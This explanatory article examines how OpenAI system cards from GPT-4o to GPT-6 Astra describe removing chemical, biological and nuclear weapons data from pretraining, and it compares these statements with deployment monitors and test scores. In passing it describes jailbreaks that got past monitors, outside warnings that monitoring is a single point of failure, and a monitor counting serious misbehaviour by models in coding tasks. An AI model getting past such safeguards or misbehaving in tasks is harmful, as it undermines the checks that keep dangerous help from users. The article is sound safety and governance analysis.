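# What closed AI developers say about filtering weapons-related data from pretraining

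## What a filtering statement is and how to read one

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Much of the text comes from the web, and a little of it relates to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Pretraining data filtering means removing selected documents from this data before the model learns from it. Filtering is appealing because it is much harder to get a model to produce information it never learned than to get around its refusals.

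GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed models. Their developers offer them through an app or a programming interface but don't release the weights (the numbers that training produces) or the training data. Since outsiders can't check what is missing from that data, the public learns about the filters largely from filtering statements. A filtering statement is any sentence in which a developer says what it removed from its training data. Most appear in system cards.

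### Who writes a system card, and what has to be in it

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, test results, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name. Google calls its version a model card, but the difference in name doesn't matter here. The developer writes the card and decides how much to disclose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives training data and safety features as examples of what a card may cover, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

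The law does little to make developers disclose filtering. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The law firm ZwillGen lists the required contents: contact details, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. The list does not include filtering of training data. Large developers might still have to disclose it, because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must also report the steps they took under their own safety frameworks. Presumably those steps would include filtering if the developer had written it into its framework.

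According to a bill digest on Plural Policy, a separate Californian law requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites by January 2026, but not necessarily in a card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice call for. A developer could therefore describe its filter fully to a regulator while telling the public little or nothing about it.

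*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of what the public cards of 14 image and video generators disclose about child safety, and explicitly warns that missing documentation does not imply missing safeguards. The same caution applies to weapons data. If a model's card doesn't mention filtering, the developer may still have filtered the data.

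### How a filter works

The developer first decides what to look for, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It then runs a classifier, a model that gives each document in the corpus a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, drops every document that scores above it, and trains the language model from scratch on the rest.

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation, so some developers run a simpler check first. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then built a classifier to review only the training documents that contained at least two of those terms. The whole pipeline used less than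 1% of the computation that training took. Filters can also work on units smaller than a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a method that hides single tokens (words or pieces of words) from the learning process and leaves the rest of the document in place.

No classifier separates the two piles cleanly, and the threshold settles which kind of mistake the developer makes more often. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents. Twenty of them contain real help with a weapon, 180 are ordinary biology and chemistry, and the other 800 are recipes, novels, match reports and so on. The classifier has no trouble with the recipes. It does have trouble telling a paper on vaccine production from instructions for growing a pathogen, because the two share most of their vocabulary and some of their methods. Three thresholds might then give these results:

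| Threshold | Documents removed | Harmful ones removed | Harmful ones missed | Ordinary science lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 19 | 1 | 71 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes almost no harmless documents but misses half of the harmful ones. At 0.2 it misses only one harmful document, but it also removes about two fifths of the model's science training data. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more harmful documents and removes 63 more harmless ones.

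Researchers describe the trade-off with two measures. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches (50%, 80% and 95% in the table). Precision is the share of removed documents that were harmful (83%, 67% and 21%). A common compromise is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses this rule, which would select 0.5 in the invented corpus. But F1 gives the two measures equal weight, and a developer who thinks that one missed document might contribute to a mass-casualty attack could reasonably prefer 0.2. O'Brien and colleagues erred on the side of removing too much for a similar reason, and their strictest filter removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents.

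A filter can miss harmful documents or remove useful ones. *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, points out that a harmful document the classifier misses remains available for ordinary pretraining. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which several pretraining filters judged the same sentences. One sentence gave practical information about a health condition, and only the filter from Dolma, an open training corpus, rejected it. A human annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with the condition would otherwise lose something useful. Because filters can disagree in this way, two developers who both filter for harm in good faith can remove different things.

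### What weapons filtering is not

System cards often mention four other measures in the same breath as weapons filtering, sometimes in the same sentence.

Filters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and personal information also remove content before training, but they don't target weapons-related data. A corpus could pass through a CSAM filter with every nerve-agent recipe intact, and removing personal information protects people's privacy without affecting what the model learns about pathogens.

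Refusal training changes the model instead of the data. After pretraining, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge, and users can sometimes get at it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps, as Bengio and colleagues note. A deployment classifier checks conversations while the model is in use and can block a question or an answer, without changing the training data or the model. It is easy to confuse with a pretraining filter because developers use the words "classifier" and "filter" for both. Readers can tell them apart by checking whether the tool scores documents before training or conversations afterwards. A deployment classifier may well be the stronger protection in practice (Bengio and colleagues rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective, though open to some attacks), but readers can't infer from it what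 the model learned.

Developers often write "harmful content" without saying what it covers, and the phrase has no settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for both CSAM and bioweapon protocols. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists safety keywords under the risk categories of NIST, the American standards institute. CBRN has its own category in that scheme, and the keyword "harm" falls under dangerous, violent or hateful content. A developer that filters "harmful content" has therefore filtered weapons data in the Singapore sense, but under the NIST scheme it may have removed only hate speech.

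According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), developers ordinarily remove duplicates, personal information and sites with unsafe, adult or low-quality material. A developer that did only this routine cleaning could truthfully write that it filters harmful content, and a reader worried about weapons would be reassured without good reason.

A more basic difficulty is that whether content is harmful depends on context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that no developer benefits from having such content in its corpus. That is easy to accept for a bioweapon protocol but much less obvious for a virology paper, which may help a model assist with dangerous work and also makes it better at biology. Even a developer who says it filters out data on biological weapons has not told the reader whether it removed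 the virology paper.

### Six questions for any filtering statement

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. They found that none had said precisely what it filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result. These missing details suggest questions to ask of any filtering statement.

1. Does the developer name weapons-related content? "CBRN", "biological weapons" or "chemical threats" would count. "Harmful", "unsafe" or "sensitive" would not, for the reasons just given.

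2. Does the developer name the method? It might be a list of terms, a classifier, human review or some mixture of these.

3. Does the developer give the filter criterion, the rule that decides what goes? This could be a written definition, the list of terms itself, or a score above a stated threshold. A developer can easily answer the question about method and leave this one open. "We used a classifier" is true of every row in the table above, whether the filter removed 12 documents or 90.

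4. Does the developer say how much it removed? A figure is informative mainly alongside the method. For a late stage of training on selected text, O'Brien and colleagues' word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. With the classifier as a second check, the figure fell to 4.96%. Both filters had the same target, so the larger number partly reflects a cruder tool.

5. Does the developer report a measured effect, meaning a difference in test results between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data? This is the most expensive item, since it means pretraining at least two models, although they can be much smaller than the one on sale. It can be done and published: at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a fall from 33.7% to 30.8% on questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing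 scores 25%.

6. Does the statement apply to the model being released? A developer may describe an experiment, a plan, or its general practice across all its models. Timing matters here as well. A filter has to run before pretraining, so a new release built on an older pretrained model carries whatever filtering the older one had.

### WMDP, and what a score near 25% means

The questions in Anthropic's experiment came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the usual public test for this kind of knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of the dangerous material. The team wrote them this way, and removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, to avoid publishing a manual.

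The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. More than half of the test is therefore about cybersecurity, and it has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate biology and chemistry scores are more useful for judging a CBRN filter than an overall score, which could hide a large change in either.

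Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score near that level suggests the model lacks the knowledge the questions test. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered roughly two thirds of the biology questions correctly, and that a technique for suppressing the knowledge after training lowered its score to about 30%. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one because, as they point out, a model may recall the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires.

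A model can also score well above the 25% expected from chance without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A filter that worked can therefore look as if it had failed. To address this, they created a subset of 868 questions that excludes every question three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone.

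A low score can mislead in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may keep hazardous knowledge but decline to answer. Released models have nearly always gone through refusal training, so a low WMDP score in a system card is not by itself evidence of a pretraining filter. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one isolates the filter's effect, provided that both were otherwise trained the same way.

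Filtering is a limited safeguard even when it leaves a real gap in a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biothreat questions they could not otherwise answer when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with web search might find such a passage itself.

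## OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5: weapons data is named

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explicitly names weapons in its statement on data filtering. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023, mostly from web crawls and standard machine-learning datasets, and added non-public material from partners, such as paywalled content and archives.

Over the following year OpenAI mentioned weapons filtering in at least four more cards. Three cover closed products (o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5), and the fourth covers gpt-oss, whose weights are public. None of these cards describes the filter in full, but OpenAI changed its wording between them, so together they give a fuller picture of the filter than any one of them.

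### The GPT-4o statement

In the GPT-4o card's section on data and training, OpenAI says it removes data that "could contribute to" harmful material or information hazards (true information that could help someone do harm). It gives CSAM, hate, violence and CBRN as examples. It says it uses its Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harmful content, and a set of safety classifiers. The section's next three items cover explicit images, personal information and pictures whose owners had opted out of training, and none concerns weapons.

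OpenAI clearly answers the question about weapons, one of the six questions for a filtering statement. The term "CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is distinct from hate speech.

OpenAI names its tools but doesn't say which of them it used to find weapons data. This matters because moderation tools typically detect abuse, threats and sexual content, which are often evident from the wording, while a protocol for growing a pathogen can read like any other lab protocol. If OpenAI relied mainly on the Moderation API, the filter might have caught violent rants about nerve gas but missed the chemistry. A classifier built for CBRN text would be a much stronger safeguard, and the phrase "safety classifiers" could cover one.

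The statement's criterion, that data "could contribute to" harm, fits a great deal of ordinary science, so OpenAI must have applied a narrower rule. It must also have chosen a threshold if the tools gave scores, as the Moderation API does. The statement doesn't give the rule, the threshold, or the amount of data OpenAI removed.

OpenAI also gives no measurement of the CBRN filter's effect alongside the statement. In the same card, it does report precision and recall for a different classifier, which checks whether GPT-4o's speech has drifted from the approved voices. For English conversations, OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. A reader would want the same two measures for the CBRN filter, short of a full comparison with an unfiltered model.

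The statement appears in the section on GPT-4o's own data, which suggests that it covers the released model, and a later card confirms this. The wording alone is less clear, because OpenAI writes in the present tense about "our datasets", which could describe general practice.

Just before the list, OpenAI says it does most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". It calls filtering "an additional layer of defense". The later measures include training the model on human preferences, having testers attack it, and monitoring how people use it.

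This is a reasonable argument for much of what OpenAI lists. Whether a violent passage is harmful depends on who reads it and why, and a filter processes only the passage. The argument is weaker for weapons data, since step-by-step instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The argument also concerns how many harms a filter can cover, so it doesn't show that filtering works badly on the harms it does cover. OpenAI cites no test results to support the argument.

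### What gpt-oss reveals about GPT-4o's filter

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", which is a closed model.

The gpt-oss card confirms that GPT-4o had a pretraining filter for weapons data. It refers to "CBRN pre-training filters", in the plural, which OpenAI could reuse on another project's data. This suggests that the filters were built specifically for CBRN content. It makes it less likely that OpenAI ran a single general-purpose filter with CBRN as one of several labels, a possibility the GPT-4o card alone leaves open. OpenAI still doesn't say whether the filters are classifiers, lists of terms or both.

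OpenAI also kept using the filters for some time. GPT-4o's pretraining data ended in October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so OpenAI ran the filters on at least some text newer than anything in GPT-4o's corpus. OpenAI doesn't mention updating them. The gpt-oss corpus also had a different make-up, with trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. A weapons filter has the most chances to remove legitimate research by mistake when the corpus is heavy in science, and the card's description of the filtering gives no error rate.

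OpenAI adds that it filtered "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It isn't clear whether the GPT-4o filters already had this emphasis or OpenAI added it for gpt-oss. If they already had it, they probably did more against biological weapons than against chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and the 2024 card was a little misleading in using "CBRN", which gives all four equal weight.

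Later in the gpt-oss card, OpenAI makes a second statement about filtering, saying it removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN. The word "certain" implies that some related data stayed in. OpenAI gives no criterion for "hazardous" in the first statement or "harmful" in the second, which leaves the decision to whoever builds the filter. Neither statement includes the amount of data removed or the effect of removing it.

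OpenAI had a particular reason to mention filtering for this release. It notes in the card that once the weights are public, it can't add safeguards or withdraw access, and an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. It is harder for an attacker to teach the model knowledge it never acquired. With a closed model, OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards applied after pretraining, which may be part of why it wrote so little about filtering the pretraining data for those models.

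### o3-mini and deep research: two statements in different places

OpenAI's o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. The series began with o1, and o3-mini followed in January 2025. OpenAI (2025) makes two statements about data filtering, six pages apart, in the o3-mini system card.

The first is in the section on data and training. It describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and then a process for reducing personal information. OpenAI goes on to say that it uses the Moderation API and safety classifiers to keep out "harmful or sensitive content", and gives sexual content involving a minor as its example. These are the same two tools as in the GPT-4o card, but the list of targets no longer includes CBRN. Anyone who read only this section would conclude that OpenAI had said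 nothing about weapons. (OpenAI kept the general sentence about data quality and risks in later cards, including the one that OpenAI published for GPT-5.)

The second statement comes under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for rating catastrophic risks. At the time, the framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including CBRN, and OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN and listed the safeguards it had added in response to growing capabilities. The first is filtering harmful training data, for example "removing sensitive content that could enable CBRN proliferation".

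In the data section, OpenAI treats filtering as a routine way to protect quality and privacy. Among the Preparedness safeguards, it presents filtering as a response to a named catastrophic risk and as part of its case for releasing the model. Readers have more reason to want details about this second use, but OpenAI gives fewer and doesn't even name the tools.

OpenAI lists the filter under the heading "mitigations introduced in o-series" and lists separately the mitigations that were new for o3-mini. The filter therefore seems to predate o3-mini, which would mean it was introduced with the earlier o-series models. But OpenAI had already described a CBRN filter in the GPT-4o card, which came out before any o-series model. OpenAI may have built a new or stricter filter for the series, but more likely "introduced" applies loosely to a list that mixes new safeguards with inherited ones. The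 gpt-oss card supports the second reading, because in August 2025 OpenAI was still reusing GPT-4o's filters.

Less than a month after o3-mini, OpenAI released deep research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. The data section of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the browsing tasks OpenAI trained the model on and does not mention filtering. The statement about weapons data again appears among the Preparedness safeguards, with the same wording as in the o3-mini card.

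The rest of that line did change. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI follows the remark on weapons data with "a PII input filter", where PII stands for personally identifiable information. In the deep research card, this becomes "an input filter". Without the abbreviation, readers can't tell that the filter protects privacy and could easily take it for a tool that blocks weapons questions from users. OpenAI probably just shortened the line, and the phrase alone doesn't show that deep research has an extra safeguard against weapons.

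The deep research statement concerns the pretraining data for o3. According to OpenAI, an early version of o3 powers deep research. The company trained that model further on browsing tasks after any pretraining filter had been applied, so the statement can't refer to a filter made for deep research alone.

OpenAI's testing of deep research also gives some evidence on whether web search can make up for what a filter removed. The test used 350 questions, never published online, about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI reports that browsing improved the score because the model found useful information, though not the answers themselves. The questions cover laboratory skill, not weapons recipes, so the result is only suggestive.

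### GPT-4.5: a reason for removal

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5, then its largest language model. Unlike deep research, GPT-4.5 was mainly an advance in pretraining, so OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to apply a filter from the start. The card (OpenAI, 2025) follows the pattern of the o3-mini card. Its data section repeats the general statement almost word for word, again with child sexual abuse material as the only example. Six pages later, among the Preparedness safeguards, OpenAI says it filtered out "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data" based on "limited or no legitimate ...".

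None of the other four cards gives a ground for removal as specific as this one. It differs from the o3-mini wording in a way that would matter a good deal in practice. Consider three documents:

- A forum post gives instructions for making a nerve agent. It could enable proliferation and has no legitimate use, so both wordings would remove it.
- A paper explains how to grow a virus for vaccine production. It could enable proliferation, since the same steps would help someone grow a virus as a weapon. But it has an obvious legitimate use. The o3-mini wording would remove it if taken literally, and the GPT-4.5 wording would keep it.
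- A study reports mutations that make a dangerous virus spread more easily. It could plainly enable proliferation. Whether its legitimate use is "limited" is something on which two virologists might disagree.

In the previous section's invented corpus of 1,000 documents, the lowest threshold removed mostly harmless documents, and the highest missed half of the harmful ones. The o3-mini wording resembles the lowest threshold, and the GPT-4.5 wording resembles the highest. "Highly targeted" also fits a high threshold, because it suggests that OpenAI wanted to lose as little ordinary science as possible and accepted that some dangerous material would remain.

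A lack of legitimate use is a reason to remove data, but it doesn't define the filter fully enough for another team to rebuild it. That team would need to know who judged legitimacy, how the judgment became a score or a list of terms, and whether OpenAI removed single documents or whole collections. The word "set" could mean either.

| Card | Date | What OpenAI says it filtered | Ground for removal | Tools named for it |
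|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | CBRN, alongside CSAM, hate and violence | Could contribute to harmful content or information hazards | Moderation API and safety classifiers |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Sensitive content | Could enable CBRN proliferation | None |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Sensitive content | Could enable CBRN proliferation | None |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A "highly targeted set" of CBRN proliferation data | Limited or no legitimate use | None |
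| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Harmful or hazardous | GPT-4o's CBRN filters |

OpenAI seems more likely to have used roughly the same filter throughout, described differently by different people, than a separate filter for each description. The deep research and GPT-4.5 cards came out within two days of each other, and GPT-4o's filters were still in use in August 2025. If the filter stayed roughly the same, the GPT-4.5 wording is probably the most accurate guide to it, because it is the most specific and fits the "certain harmful data" of the gpt-oss card. All five statements would then describe a narrow filter that left most dual-use biology in the training data. This is an inference from wording, and a single published threshold or percentage could overturn it.

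### Why the test scores don't measure the filter

The Preparedness sections of these cards report many results for "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions of a model. Because OpenAI lists pretraining filters among its mitigations, a reader could assume that the first version was trained on unfiltered data and the second on filtered data. On that reading, the difference between their results would measure the effect of filtering, which the statements about filtering do not give.

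The pre-mitigation model differed from the released model in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, according to the o3-mini card. OpenAI trained it to be helpful even when a request was dangerous and left out the released model's safety training. Nothing in the card's explanation suggests that OpenAI repeated pretraining on unfiltered data. Both versions presumably learned from the same filtered corpus, so comparing them shows the effect of refusal training.

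The GPT-4.5 results fit this explanation. OpenAI asked long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The pre-mitigation model scored 59% on magnification, the stage of producing more of an agent, and between 0% and 28% on the other four. The post-mitigation model scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. On the biology questions from WMDP, which are multiple-choice and less openly dangerous, the pre-mitigation model scored 83% and the post-mitigation model scored 85%. If the post-mitigation model had lost knowledge to a filter, its WMDP score should have been lower than the pre-mitigation model's.

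Those WMDP scores are far above what a model could get by guessing or by always choosing the longest answer. OpenAI's other models did at least as well. The deep research card reports 86% for o1 and o3-mini, and 90% for deep research with browsing. The filters therefore left the models with most of the biology that WMDP covers.

A WMDP score of about 85% doesn't show whether the filters worked. WMDP mostly covers precursors to dangerous knowledge, so a filter aimed only at documents with little or no legitimate use should barely change the score, even if it worked perfectly.

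Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o doesn't show the effect of filtering either, since OpenAI says it filtered CBRN data for both models. GPT-4.5 scored 15 percentage points higher on the virology troubleshooting questions and also did better on expert questions about radiological and nuclear topics. But GPT-4.5 is larger and more knowledgeable, which could easily account for the gains.

The nearest thing to a measured effect comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper that OpenAI researchers published alongside gpt-oss (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeat that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters, and add that it also cut several biology-related pretraining datasets by a factor of about two. To see whether this made a difference, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that had not had the same cut. The two perform similarly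 on general tests (on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b scores 80.1% and o4-mini 81.4%), so gpt-oss should have fallen behind on biology if the cut had worked.

After training both models to answer without refusing, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect and that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

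The first conclusion seems fair, but the second goes further than the comparison allows, because halving a dataset is very different from removing dangerous documents. Suppose ten papers explain the same technique and each has an even chance of being dropped. The chance that all ten are dropped is 1 in 1,024, and on average five remain for the model to learn from. A filter for that technique would be meant to remove all ten. So a model could lose half of its biology data and keep nearly all of its biology knowledge, while a filter that targeted specific techniques might leave a real gap in that knowledge even if it removed far fewer documents.

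The comparison is even less informative about GPT-4o's CBRN filter. OpenAI's statements about the o-series suggest that o4-mini may have had a weapons filter too, in which case the filter's effect would cancel out. If o4-mini had no such filter, the result would be mildly discouraging, because gpt-oss had both the filter and the halved data and still showed no visible loss on these tests. Even then, the two models differ in other ways that could hide an effect.

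## OpenAI from o3 to GPT-6: the wording becomes general

Most OpenAI system cards have a short section near the start on data and training. In April 2025 that section contained three sentences on filtering. By September 2026 OpenAI had cut them to one and named only personal information as a target. Readers had more reason to ask about filtering by then, because over the same period OpenAI had decided that its models might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It had built several safeguards in response.

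### o3 and o4-mini: weapons data is still there

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. (Their card on OpenAI's website is dated March 2024, which must be a mistake, since it compares the models with o3-mini, released ten months later.) In the card's data section, OpenAI says it uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers to "help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". The only example it gives is "sexual content involving a minor".

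As with o3-mini, the statement about weapons comes later in the card. It is near the end, in a list of safeguards against catastrophic risks. One of them is filtering harmful training data, for example "removing sensitive content that could enable CBRN proliferation".

OpenAI had used the same words for o3-mini and deep research, and probably copied them into the o3 card. That card was the first under a revised Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical capability instead of all of CBRN. Radiological and nuclear weapons were no longer among the tracked risks, but the card's sentence about filtering still covered them.

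Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, but OpenAI lists the filter among the mitigations in place for o3 and o4-mini. Both models they compared had apparently learned from filtered data, so the comparison can't show what the CBRN filters achieved.

OpenAI gives no figures for the filter, but it does for a new deployment safeguard in the same section. The safeguard is a reasoning model that monitors conversations about biological and chemical risk and can block answers. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI ran its blocking rules over those conversations, the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI adds that the test doesn't cover attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them.

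### Two small edits by March 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) repeats the o3 card's three sentences on filtering word for word. GPT-5 is a set of faster and more deliberate models with a router that chooses between them, and one paragraph covers them all. It opens with "Like OpenAI's other models" and reads as an account of OpenAI's usual practice, so it gives little information about how the data for any one model was handled.

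By March 2026 OpenAI had edited the last of the three sentences. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a fast model for everyday use, omits the Moderation API and mentions only "safety classifiers". These now "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. The example is unchanged.

Dropping the reference to the Moderation API matters because outsiders can test that tool but can't test classifiers that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI offers the API to other developers, so anyone can check whether it flags a passage about nerve agents. The edit might reflect a change of tools, or OpenAI might have decided that the general term was enough.

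Adding "or reduce" makes the claim weaker but more accurate, because every classifier misses some documents. The change isn't evidence that the filter got worse.

The GPT-5.3 Instant card contains nothing about weapons data. This omission is weak evidence about the filter, because the card is only a few pages long and has no section on the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI had usually put its weapons statement. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.2 card for its approach to safety.

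### One sentence for Astra

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, after GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may have shortened the wording in several steps. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single sentence on the subject, which describes Astra as drawing on a variety of data and as "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information".

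The classifiers, the harmful content and the example of sexual material have all disappeared. So has the phrase about filtering to "mitigate potential risks". The word "including" implies that the pipeline has other purposes, but OpenAI doesn't name any. (Taken literally, the sentence has the model going through the filter and not the data, which suggests that nobody agonized over the drafting.)

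| Card | Date | Filtering tools named in the data section | Example of harmful content | Biological and chemical rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Sexual content involving a minor | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No data section | No data section | High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Sexual content involving a minor | High (thinking model) |
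| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | Safety classifiers | Sexual content involving a minor | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None | None | High |

In the Astra sentence, OpenAI answers only the last of the six questions for a filtering statement, whether the statement applies to the model being released. The sentence is about Astra itself, while the older ones described "our data processing pipeline" in general. OpenAI does not say in it whether the filtering covered weapons-related data, what method and criterion it used, how much data it removed, or what effect it had.

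### Pretraining data and alignment

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits pretraining data with a safety benefit unrelated to weapons. It says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning better at respecting safety limits and staying within its assigned task. OpenAI says the improvements range from "the composition of our pre-training data" to how it grades the model during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

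OpenAI does not explain in the card's alignment section how it changed that composition. It could have removed text, such as stories in which AI systems deceive their makers, added examples of good conduct, or changed the proportions of different kinds of text. OpenAI does describe teaching Astra its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior, through a large and varied set of examples.

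In that section, OpenAI reports rerunning 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the pretraining data, so the data might account for most of the improvement or almost none of it.

### The safeguards that come with a High rating

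OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. This was ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for the user. A High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5's thinking model a month later, and treats Astra as High too.

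Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes them at length. They rest on a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories:

- Biological weaponization is help with bioweapons work that is "unlikely to have any legitimate use", such as getting around the checks that companies run on DNA orders.
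- High-risk dual-use biology is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent. It counts even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to run an experiment.

OpenAI built several layers of protection around these categories:

1. Safety training teaches the model to refuse every request for help with weaponization, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.
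2. Two monitors check all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then decides which category it belongs to and whether the user may see it.
3. Account enforcement combines automated scans with review by specialists. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police.
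4. A rapid-response team fixes jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), and a bug bounty pays outside researchers to find them.
5. A trusted access program, which OpenAI was still building at the time, gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefense detailed answers on dual-use topics. It still blocks weaponization.
6. Security controls protect the weights from theft, including those of versions that OpenAI trained to answer without refusing.

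OpenAI does not mention a pretraining filter in this list or anywhere else in the card. It says its protections "start with how the underlying model is trained", but then describes safety training.

The omission matters because a filter would still have an effect if a jailbreak got past the monitors, or if someone stole the weights and ran the model without monitors or account bans. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research group that also tested the agent, warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

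OpenAI documents its monitors in far more detail than its pretraining filter. It gives the categories the monitors use and says it set the biology classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, that classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of what it flagged was unrelated to biology. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get higher recall, and that the monitors will sometimes block harmless requests. It has not published these kinds of detail about the filter.

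OpenAI has since changed the training layer. With GPT-5, it moved from outright refusals toward "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI argues that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly in biology, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. It made Astra more resistant to jailbreaks and trained it to apply stricter limits on dual-use topics to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also mentions classifiers that back up the model's refusals in production, and concludes that its High safeguards should stay in place.

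### The EU summary of Astra's training content

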